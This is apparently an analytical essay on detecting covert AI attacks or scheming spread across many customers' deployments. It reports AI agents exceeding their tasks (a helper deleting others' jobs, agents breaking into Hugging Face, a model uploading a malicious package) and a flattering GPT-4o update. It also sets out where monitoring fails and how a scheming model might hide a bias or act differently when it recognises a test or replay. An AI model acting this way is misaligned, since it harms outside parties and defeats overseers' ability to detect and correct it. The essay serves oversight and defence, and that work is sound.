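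Anthropic's tests had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but their complaints did not point to one cause because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have later requests go there, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing unusual. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

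Privacy rules, though there are good reasons for them, also slowed the engineers down. The engineers generally could not read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce, even though users were already complaining about the problem. An investigator looking into a suspected attack spread across deployments would face the same restriction and would have no user complaints to work from.

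Tests can miss a fault that all the traffic together would reveal. To take a made-up example, suppose the model normally fails 5% of requests, and a fault doubles this to 10% for the 0.8% of requests that are misrouted. The overall failure rate rises to 5.04%. In a test of 10,000 questions, that rise would be only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to notice. In 10 million real requests, it would be 5.8 standard deviations. But the developer would have to know which real requests had failed, and it usually does not. It would also have to rule out other causes of such a small shift. Anthropic responded to the faults in part by running its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, but these tests identify failures only on the test questions.

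OpenAI's best-known fault of this kind came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model excessively flattering and too ready to agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests had looked good and that people who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it went ahead. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

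OpenAI caught this change within days, much faster than Anthropic caught the misrouted requests. The flattery appeared in a large share of conversations, and people could recognise it and post examples. OpenAI's failure to catch it before release is more relevant to attacks spread across many deployments. The results OpenAI had pooled from many users favoured the update, because people often like being flattered. One training change had even rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. More data of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

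### Faults that nobody complained about

Nobody complains about a missing safeguard, so this kind of fault can last much longer than one that users report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people used the models without these classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the August report.

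*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they flagged. A reviewer would have seen no flags from this traffic, as if nothing suspicious had happened. Even one flag per million exchanges would have produced 133 over the period, so the absence of flags was a warning sign that a simple count could have caught. When Anthropic later had a model check the transcripts it had kept, the model flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This was a fault in a safeguard, not a change in a model's behaviour, but it gives developers a good reason to check that their monitors still produce a normal number of alerts.

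In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the helper agents that the main agent started. People discovered the problem because one of the helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. Anthropic might never have known if the helper had done something less disruptive.

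The three hacking incidents that Anthropic found by looking back through its cybersecurity tests had also gone unnoticed, even though one affected outsiders directly. Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that a model uploaded a malicious package, which was then downloaded 15 times. It is unclear what Zvi's figure of 141,006 counts. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar describes it as the number of runs that the company reviewed, not the number with open internet access, and complains that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

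### How a deliberate change might differ

A deliberate change could be harder to find than these accidents. Developers needed complaints to find the faults of 2025, even though the faults made answers visibly worse and nobody was hiding them. The biased model would produce working code, and the bias would change only about 0.018% of the 10,000 companies' actions. The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests, about 44 times that share.

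In other respects, an attack could be easier to detect than Anthropic's faults were. Those faults caused many kinds of mistake, which is why they looked like random variation. A repeated bias has to favour something in particular, and a package name is much easier to count than a slightly worse answer. A model might also write in its reasoning that it chose the package for a hidden purpose, which is evidence an accident cannot leave, and one such transcript would justify searching all the others.

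Without a transcript like that, the developer might notice the bias and still not pursue it. Anthropic said in February that it was more likely to put a well-staffed team on a major problem, and less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a slight preference for the obscure package is that kind of failure until someone changes the package.

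## Who besides the developer could see the pattern

Others could detect two of the three forms of spread attack without the developer's help. A registry's download counts would show the obscure package's growth, and the volunteer would notice a flood of similar messages. Hardly anyone outside the developer could connect the pieces of the divided plan.

| Observer | Repeated bias | Common target | Divided plan | What it lacks |
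|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside target | No | Yes | No | Which model wrote to it, and whether users asked for this |
| Package registry | Yes, if the bias concerns packages | No | Unlikely | Who or what chose the package |
| Cloud platform | Yes | Yes | Only if it serves all three companies | Customers who use other platforms or buy directly |
| Security firm | Perhaps | If the target is a client | Unlikely before any harm | The model's part in events |
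| Group of customers | Yes | Yes, if they record outgoing messages | Only if all three companies belong | A reason to share records |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Effects inside customers' systems |

These answers assume that each observer keeps suitable records and looks at them. The developer's main advantage is that it can often see what the user asked for and what the model added, which lets it tell whether the model is the cause.

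### Outside targets

The volunteer has the best view of the messages because they all arrive in one inbox, whichever cloud platform served the model. The volunteer would notice the surge at once but might blame a faulty release. If the volunteer wrote back and several engineers replied that they never asked for the messages to be sent, the volunteer would naturally suspect the model.

Hugging Face, the target of OpenAI's agents in July, reported the attack before OpenAI had fully investigated it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate fully came three days later, and on July 21 OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. A target can therefore recognise an attack by AI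 agents, although in this case the public learned whose agents they were only from the developer. However, a break-in is much easier to recognise as an attack than a polite message is.

Other targets may notice less or say nothing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident that nobody had made public.

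### Package registries

A registry counts downloads from everyone, including companies that run a model on their own machines. Suppose the obscure package normally has 20,000 downloads a month, and each company that adopts it downloads it 30 times a month through automated builds. In its first month, the bias would bring in about 1,600 extra companies. The next month, those companies would add 48,000 downloads, more than tripling the total.

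PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, publishes download counts, so outsiders could find this growth too. They would also find many small packages that grew just as fast for innocent reasons, such as a mention in a popular tutorial. The counts don't show whether a person or a model chose the package. Companies that keep their own copies of packages may download each one only once, which would hide some of the growth.

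Download totals don't help detect a small attack. The malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded had only 15 downloads. Unlike the developer, the registry receives every new release, so it could examine a fast-growing package's next version before thousands of companies install it.

### Cloud platforms

If a quarter of the 10,000 companies used Amazon Bedrock, AWS would see the package about 500 times a month instead of the usual 50, which gives a score of 64. AWS could also compare several developers' models on similar work. If the package's share rose tenfold in Claude's code but not in code from OpenAI's models, a tutorial would be an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both. Models normally differ in the choices they make, so this comparison works better for sudden changes than for long-standing preferences.

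AWS does not currently keep the records it would need to see the pattern. For most OpenAI models it stores only flagged traffic, and it exempts four of the downloadable ones even from that. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS itself runs on Bedrock, can also use the Fable models with zero data retention until December 31, 2026. AWS would therefore have to count the model's choices as requests passed through. It would also have to combine counts across accounts, since it runs each developer's models in a separate account in each region.

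The existing system looks for customers who break the rules. AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic, and AWS can ask a customer for an explanation by email or suspend the customer's access. An earlier version used classifier scores to find recurring behaviour in models from Amazon and other developers. A company whose model picked an odd package hasn't broken any rules, so neither version would be likely to flag it.

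### Security firms

A security firm that protects many companies can see what software does after installation, which the developer usually cannot. In July 2026, Microsoft Threat Intelligence reported a method it named CaptiveCrunch, which steals data and spreads malware through hotel wifi. Anthropic later described the same method in its account of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that used Claude. Anthropic's investigation also covered the group's plans and found more than 20 organisations among its targets. Although this case involved people misusing an AI, it shows that a security firm can identify a campaign's methods without the AI developer's records.

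Suppose a firm protects 500 of the 10,000 companies and keeps a list of the software each one has installed. After a year of the bias, about 455 would have the package instead of about 105. The firm would have little reason to ask why a harmless package was so common. It would be more likely to notice when the changed release began contacting the same unfamiliar server from hundreds of clients at once. By then it would be too late to prevent the attack, but perhaps early enough to limit the damage.

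The divided plan could mislead such a firm. In the example, the model wrote the security firm's "low risk" rating, so other companies that relied on it would be less likely to investigate the package.

### Customers who compare records

A fairly small group of customers could find the package bias. If 100 of the companies counted every package the model chose, they would find this one about 20 times a month, compared with twice without the bias. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, even among hundreds of thousands of package names. This is strong evidence that the developer is not the only one who could detect a repeated bias.

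Getting companies to share their counts is difficult, especially when some members of the group are competitors. They could send the counts to a trusted intermediary, much as banks pool information about crime. US state and local governments already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, one of the services covered in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But such centres mostly pass on known threats. To find the package, the group would have to count ordinary choices before anyone suspected a problem.

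The group would be almost useless against a divided plan. If the plan's three pieces went to three companies chosen at random, the chance that all three companies belonged to a group of 100 would be one in a million.

### What developers tell one another

Developers share information about dangers from advanced AI through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists those members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The owners of the three largest cloud platforms are therefore already in the same agreement as the developers whose models they resell.

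The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as poisoned training data or ways around safeguards
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously

If someone had created the package bias by tampering with the training data, the first category would clearly cover it. A bias of unknown origin might fit too, since the category includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality". Members may use what they receive to improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour. Anthropic could therefore probably give Amazon the package's name to look for on Bedrock. Whether Amazon could send back a count would also depend on its contracts with customers.

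The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. This is the closest arrangement to joint detection across developers, but it concerns misuse by outsiders, and a developer that suspects its own model has more to lose by telling its rivals.

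The forum shares findings, not customers' records, so at least one member has to notice something first. The forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers. Package registries and security firms would be at least as useful as those developers for finding an attack spread across many customers.

### Where the developer's view ends

Reliable figures for how much use passes through each channel are hard to find. Revenue would be a poor substitute, because customers pay different prices for the same amount of work. It is still possible to calculate how much a gap would matter:

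| Share of customers whose records the developer holds | Package bias, score after a month | Messages to the volunteer that it sees | Chance of holding all three pieces of the divided plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 127 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Half | 90 | 500 | 12.5% |
| One in ten | 40 | 100 | 0.1% |

A developer with records from only a tenth of the customers would still easily find the package bias and the messages. It would have trouble finding a narrower bias. If the bias applied to only 1 in 50 relevant tasks, the score after a year would be less than 3, compared with nearly 9 with full records. Serving models through cloud platforms therefore mainly makes narrow biases and divided plans harder for the developer to detect.

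With a downloadable model, which companies can run on private machines, the developer may see no requests. The registry, the target and the security firm would still see the effects. Outsiders can also investigate by testing the model as often as they like. Given 100,000 configuration tasks, a biased model would choose the obscure package about 1,000 times, compared with 100 without the bias. Such testing could fail if the bias appeared only in circumstances that the researcher did not reproduce, or if companies had modified their copies.

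Activity can also be split among several developers' models. Models from different companies would not normally share a bias, but they could if the developers trained on the same poisoned public text or if one trained its model on another's outputs. Each developer could then find the bias in its own records. A cloud platform that compared the models might wrongly conclude that nothing was unusual, because they would all favour the package. The split would hinder detection more for a plan divided into pieces. If three pieces were placed at random among three developers of equal size, one developer would hold all three pieces only one time in nine.

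### What developers must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
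- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. The New York bill as introduced (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the reporting period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms the final law's 72-hour limit. California and New York require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

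The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or credit decisions, to report them to national authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that an incident counts under the high-risk rules only if it leads to one of four harmful outcomes, which include death and serious harm to health.

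| Rules | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
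| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | Depends on the harm | December 2, 2027 for many systems |

The last date is new. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026.

### Whether a weak pattern would count

A developer that found the package bias before anyone changed the package would almost certainly not have to report it under these rules. Nobody would have suffered injury or loss, so in the American states only the deception clause could apply. The developer would know only that the model chose one package too often, not that the model was deceiving it, let alone that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. New York's "reasonable belief" rule would not change this, because the belief must still concern an incident that meets the definition.

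The attack on Hugging Face suggests how high the threshold is. Arnold and Llerena think the deception clause arguably did not cover it, mainly because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is far from mass harm. California reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. An unexplained preference for a package surely would not qualify if hundreds of agents breaking into another company did not.

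Even after the harmful release, the law might not apply immediately. If 9,100 companies had installed the package, they would have to lose about $110,000 each, on average, for the total to reach $1 billion. One release that damaged them all could reasonably count as a single incident, but thousands of small, separate losses might not, even if they added up to as much.

The EU rules set a lower threshold for harm, but they still require some harm before a developer must report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code for general-purpose models, gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers must report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused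 one of these events. That standard would help after the package's harmful release, when the cause might still be uncertain, but it doesn't cover a suspicious pattern with no such event.

Under the code, developers should keep track of relevant information before they learn of a serious incident, because by then evidence may be scattered or lost. Their reports must eventually include any patterns that seem connected to the incident, including totals of near misses. A developer following the code might therefore record the package bias for months and tell the AI Office only after the package had caused serious harm.

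Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should instead ask for information likely to change their understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would allow combined, anonymous ones. Periodic reports would suit a weak pattern, which may have no clear date and become convincing only after several months. The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad mandatory definitions because too many reports could bury the serious ones, and it prefers voluntary sharing for anomalies and near misses. Its objection is fair if developers must report every odd total within 72 hours, but a short quarterly list of patterns that the developer had investigated and could not explain would be manageable.

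Members of the public, including the volunteer, can report a critical safety incident in California, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not list registries, cloud platforms or customers as recipients, though they could check how far the package had spread. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies directly.

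## Measured gains from pooling in banking and drug safety

Banks and drug regulators already look for weak patterns scattered across institutions that may not freely share their records. In simulations, banks that pooled information caught more money launderers and raised far fewer false alarms. A U.S. system for monitoring drugs and vaccines has measured side effects too rare for most single insurers to notice, without collecting everyone's medical records in one place. However, banks and drug regulators usually know what kind of harm they are looking for, and an AI developer may not.

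### Money split among banks

Money laundering hides where illegal money came from. Suppose a gang has €90,000 and ten people each pay €9,000 of it into their own accounts. They pass most of it to accounts at other banks, and two weeks later it reaches a company the gang controls. Each bank sees a few customers receive money and send it on, which is ordinary.

This is more like the divided plan than the package bias, because the steps differ and each reveals little on its own. But a transfer record lists both the sending and receiving accounts, so banks that pool their records can link the steps exactly. The pieces of the divided plan share only a package name, and a developer has to work out whether that matters.

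*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, measured how much pooling payment data helps detect money laundering. The researchers could not easily get real payments from many banks, so they simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They planted laundering schemes in the data, then searched for them using one institution's payments, one country's payments, and all six countries' payments combined.

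The study compared fixed rules, which many banks use, with several machine-learning models. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts as well as each account's own activity. With data from all six countries, it found about 80% of the launderers.

### Privacy methods and what they cost

The researchers then tried to get similar results without exposing customers' details. They first encrypted all the data with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but the encrypted data was too large to handle even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. Instead, they encrypted the details that identify people and had each bank add random noise to the rest.

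They also tested federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared detection model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model. In the hybrid arrangement, each country pooled its banks' protected records, and the countries then used federated learning to train a model together.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false alarms, compared with rules at single banks |
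|---|---|---|
| Rules at single banks | Up to 25% | None |
| Machine learning at single banks | More than twice as many as rules | About 40% |
| Protected records pooled in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Hybrid | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Protected records pooled across countries | About 75% | About 80% |
| Federated learning only, no pooled records | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

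Privacy protection therefore lowered performance by about five percentage points when all the countries pooled their records. This loss is modest, but it would vary with how much noise the banks add.

The hub's headline result is that pooling with machine learning finds up to three times as many launderers as single banks using rules. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because a single bank could more than double its detection rate by switching to machine learning alone. Pooling then raised the rate from somewhat over half to about 80%, or 75% with privacy protection.

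The effect on false alarms is more impressive. For every 100 false alarms that rules raise at single banks, machine learning would raise about 60 without pooling and about 25 with pooling within each country. This matters because, by estimates the hub cites, 90% to 95% of banks' alerts are false. A developer with few investigators would benefit from a similar reduction.

The arrangement without pooled records most resembles customer-held monitoring of AI. It found many individual launderers, but it could miss the links between them, and it raised about as many false alarms as single banks using machine learning without cooperating. Pooling within a country revealed only the part of a scheme inside that country, and only pooling all six countries' records revealed the structure of a scheme that crossed borders. Better detection software at each customer would probably have the same limitation.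 It might flag more suspicious actions without showing that any of them belonged together.

Laundering was also easier to detect in the simulation than it would be in real life. Every institution recorded payments in the same format with nothing missing, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and the launderers never changed their methods. The BIS Innovation Hub wants trials with real payments, and *Project Aurora* (2025), a later project page, says that a second phase will work towards them.

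### A smaller gain in a fairer comparison

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives a better idea of what pooling alone adds, because it used equivalent machine-learning models with and without pooling. It simulated a year of payments in one country, with 308 million transactions, 1.8 million accounts and eight banks. The banks knew a lot about their own customers. The payment system's operator saw payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each, with coded identities for the sender and receiver.

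| Who searched | Illicit accounts found, all schemes | Illicit accounts found, new kinds of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Banks separately | 44% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 41% |

The view of the whole network was thus slightly worse than the banks' separate views, but combining them worked better than using either alone. A developer and its customers are in much the same position, since the developer sees a little about many companies and each company sees a lot about itself. The overall gain was only 12%, but pooling doubled detection accuracy for some complicated schemes that used many accounts at different banks. It did little for schemes that used few accounts or relied partly on cash.

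The banks did best by learning from past investigations when to trust the payment system's scores. To do the same, a developer would have to ask customers what they found after each alert, which a one-way alert system doesn't allow.

In Hertha, models trained on confirmed laundering found 39% of the illicit accounts in the payment system's data. Models that flagged unusual accounts without training on known cases found 6%, and 92% to 95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. This is Hertha's most discouraging result for detecting AI attacks spread across customers, because nobody has documented such an attack and a developer therefore has no confirmed cases to train on.

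This is less of a problem for the package bias, which a developer can find by counting, without any examples, but it is a serious problem for the divided plan, where the developer would have to recognise a suspicious combination among many innocent ones. Still, models trained on seven kinds of laundering found 31% of the accounts in three kinds absent from their training data. A developer could plant several kinds of artificial attack in test records, train a detector on some of them and check whether it finds the others. Success would be encouraging, though a real attack might not resemble any of the planted ones.

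### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

Five Dutch banks set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020 to look for patterns that none of them could see alone. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly. The chairman of the Dutch banking association, quoted in PONT Data&Privacy's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet*, called joint monitoring the only way to discover such patterns. TMNL replaced identifying details with codes and, at that stage, covered only business customers, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024).

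A Dutch bill would have gone much further by letting banks pool all their customers' transactions, except private individuals' payments under €100. The Dutch data protection authority called this a "banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). The Rage reports that campaigners also argued that TMNL itself was illegal because Dutch law did not let banks outsource transaction monitoring.

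The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation limits sharing to customers associated with a higher risk and customers about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they are, according to a comparison attached to Dutch parliamentary papers (*verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*). In July 2024, the banks concluded that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began winding TMNL down (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

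Restricting the pool to accounts rated higher-risk is a reasonable protection for bank customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. But it removes much of the benefit of pooling, which is to find patterns among customers who do not look suspicious. If banks rate a fifth of accounts as higher-risk, and a scheme uses four accounts that are no more likely than others to get that rating, all four would be in the pool in only 1 of 625 cases.

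A similar rule for AI developers' monitoring, which the regulation does not govern, would be even more damaging. In the package example, none of the 10,000 companies has done anything suspicious, so a developer that could pool only suspicious customers' records would have nothing to pool. A rule that instead limited the developer to counting certain data, such as public package names, would protect customers without preventing detection.

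Other parts of the regulation would suit AI better. Under the European Union's article *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), supervisors must check a partnership's safeguards before it starts. Members must record every exchange, and a bank may not drop a customer because of another member's information unless it has assessed that information itself. A similar duty to assess shared information would protect an honest company that a developer had mistakenly linked to an attack.

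Banks can form partnerships under these rules from July 10, 2027. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, is writing guidelines with the EU's anti-money-laundering authority and plans to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027. TMNL's banks closed a working system three years before its legal replacement could begin. A developer that builds pooled monitoring before the law is clear similarly risks having to close it.

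### One question for every record-holder

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids a central pool of medical records. Congress ordered it in 2007 to build what became the Sentinel System, which uses records held by health insurers and other organisations. Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) describes how it answers a question:

1. Someone writes the question as a computer program and submits it over a secure network.
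2. Each organisation retrieves the program, reviews it and runs it on its own records.
3. The organisation reviews the results before sending them back.
4. The coordinating centre combines the results from all the organisations.

The same program works everywhere because each organisation first converts its records into a common format. According to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, the organisations send only results that do not identify patients. These are usually totals, but some questions require information about individuals, such as who received a vaccine on a particular date. The organisations send this without names or other direct identifiers.

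According to FDA's *CDER Conversation*, the main reason to combine sources is to get far larger samples than any one source could provide, and reusable programs save the FDA from writing new code for every question. By July 2011, Sentinel's pilot already covered about 99 million health plan members, according to *Design considerations, architecture, and use of the Mini-Sentinel distributed data system*.

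A study of rotavirus vaccines, which protect infants from severe diarrhoea, shows why this size matters. A manufacturer withdrew an earlier vaccine in 1999 because of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih and colleagues (2014) used the pilot to check whether newer vaccines had the same side effect. With records from three health plans, they found about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq, one of the newer vaccines.

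The study included about 508,000 first doses, so this rate amounts to only seven or eight extra cases. A plan with a tenth of those doses would expect fewer than one extra case and would probably have noticed nothing. The main analysis compared the period soon after each infant's vaccination with a later period for the same infant, so lasting differences between infants could not explain the result. The researchers also confirmed the cases against medical records, because insurers' diagnosis codes can be wrong. Customers' security teams would similarly need to keep enough text to check what a count appears to show.

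The study searched health-plan records from 2004 to mid-2011, and the FDA did not announce the results until June 2013. Few AI models stay in use that long. But the package bias would be obvious to a developer from one month of counts.

Sentinel can miss a drug's harm when a patient changes insurers. If a patient takes a drug while with one insurer and falls ill after moving to another, the first insurer's totals include the drug, the second's include the illness, and the FDA normally cannot connect the two. This could happen often, because patients regularly enter and leave the database. DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System* reports that by 2019 the database had gathered information on more than 300 million patients but was still adding new data for only 70 million of them. Totals from separate record-holders would miss an AI attack split across customers' deployments for the same reason.

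### How far the comparison holds for AI

Sentinel is good evidence that companies could count the model's package choices in their own records, without a central store of customers' text. They would need a common format, as Sentinel's partners do. The model's tool calls are already structured, but customers define most of their own tools, so one company's "install" might be another's "add_dependency". Someone would have to match these names before adding up the companies' counts.

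A model with a hidden goal might change its behaviour if it learned what the developer was counting, whereas a vaccine's side effects don't change because the FDA is looking for them. Money launderers are a better comparison in this respect because they also adapt. In Hertha's simulations, the detection rate for banks working separately fell from 52% for familiar schemes to 33% for new ones. Pooling helped most with the new schemes, but the banks still missed 59% of the accounts involved.

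Drug regulators also usually know what to count. Researchers knew from the earlier vaccine to look for intussusception after vaccination, so they could test one suspected harm instead of thousands. Banks don't know which accounts are used for laundering, but they know that laundered money has to move between accounts, and they have decades of past cases. A developer can make up for some of its uncertainty about what to count by counting every package, outside recipient and security setting. This would produce more false alarms, and the counts still would not reveal a plan divided across deployments.

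## Confirming the cause and responding

Suppose the developer counts package names every day, and on the first day after a model update the obscure package appears 67 times instead of the usual 7. The rise is too large to be chance, but the count alone doesn't show its cause. The developer has to rule out several ordinary causes before blaming the model, and needs still more evidence to show that the model is scheming.

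### Six explanations for one count

Users may want the package more. Many companies may have copied the same prompt template that mentions it. Someone may have written web pages to influence any model that reads them, or may be using many accounts to make the package look popular. The remaining explanations are a fault in the model's training, including tampered training data, or scheming by the model.

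The developer can distinguish most of these causes with two tests. One gives the same tasks to the old model, and the other gives them to the new model after removing web pages and shared instructions.

| Explanation | Old model, same tasks | New model, outside text removed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demand | Picks it often | Picks it often | Users ask for it by name |
| Prompt template | Picks it often | Returns to normal | Many accounts use the same instructions |
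| Poisoned web pages | Picks it often | Returns to normal | The model read the same pages first |
| Human campaign | Picks it often | Depends on the method | New or related accounts make most of the requests |
| Training fault | Rarely picks it | Picks it often | The name is unusually common in the training data |
| Scheming | Rarely picks it | Picks it often, unless it recognises the test | The model's reasoning mentions a hidden purpose |

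Causes can also combine. A poisoned page might affect a new model but not the old one, so the developer should test both models with and without the page. If only the new model with the page picks the package too often, going back to the old model or removing the page would stop the rise.

### Comparing versions during a release

In a staged release, the developer first moves a random 5% of customers to the new model. These customers and the rest have access to the same web pages and templates, and changes in demand affect both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the model is the cause. This avoids most of the problem of a drifting baseline. The developer should assign whole customers, not single requests, because either model will tend to keep using a package that a project already contains. If everyone already has the new model, the developer can make the same comparison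 by moving a random group back to the old one.

The number of tasks needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To tell 1.0% from 1.1%, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.0208 / 0.000001, or about 160,000 trials per version. With 5% of the 10,000 companies on the new model, collecting them would take about ten days.

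Testing for the package bias, a rise from 0.1% to 1%, takes only about 1,100 tasks per version, or three days. If the bias applied to only 1 task in 50, the test would take about 530,000 tasks per version. But if the developer correctly guessed what triggers the bias and tested only tasks with that trigger, 1,100 would again be enough. Varying a suspected trigger can therefore save a lot of work and help explain the behaviour.

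These numbers are correct only if the tasks are independent, so the developer should count only the first choice in each project. It should also use new tasks rather than those that set off the alarm, because when a developer watches 10,000 patterns, the ones that cross the threshold do so partly by luck.

### Why a replay can mislead

The developer can also replay stored conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a candidate model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replay had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

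The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size would make the biased model's rate of 1% look like 0.05%, below the normal rate for the package. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. The developer should therefore first replay the new model's own recent tasks and check that the excess appears. If it doesn't, the replay can't rule out the model as the cause.

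Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, servers and earlier results. Letting a suspect model act on a customer's live systems could cause the harm under investigation, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. A developer has all of these for its own staff's sessions but rarely for its customers', and the main study left out business and API traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated tests of customer-service agents, likewise replaces any tool that changes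 something with a synthetic response, so it does not test lasting effects.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a replay. In the OpenAI study, a detector labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test sessions. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This makes replay a better check for scheming than conventional tests, but a model that recognised even some of the replays could behave well in those.

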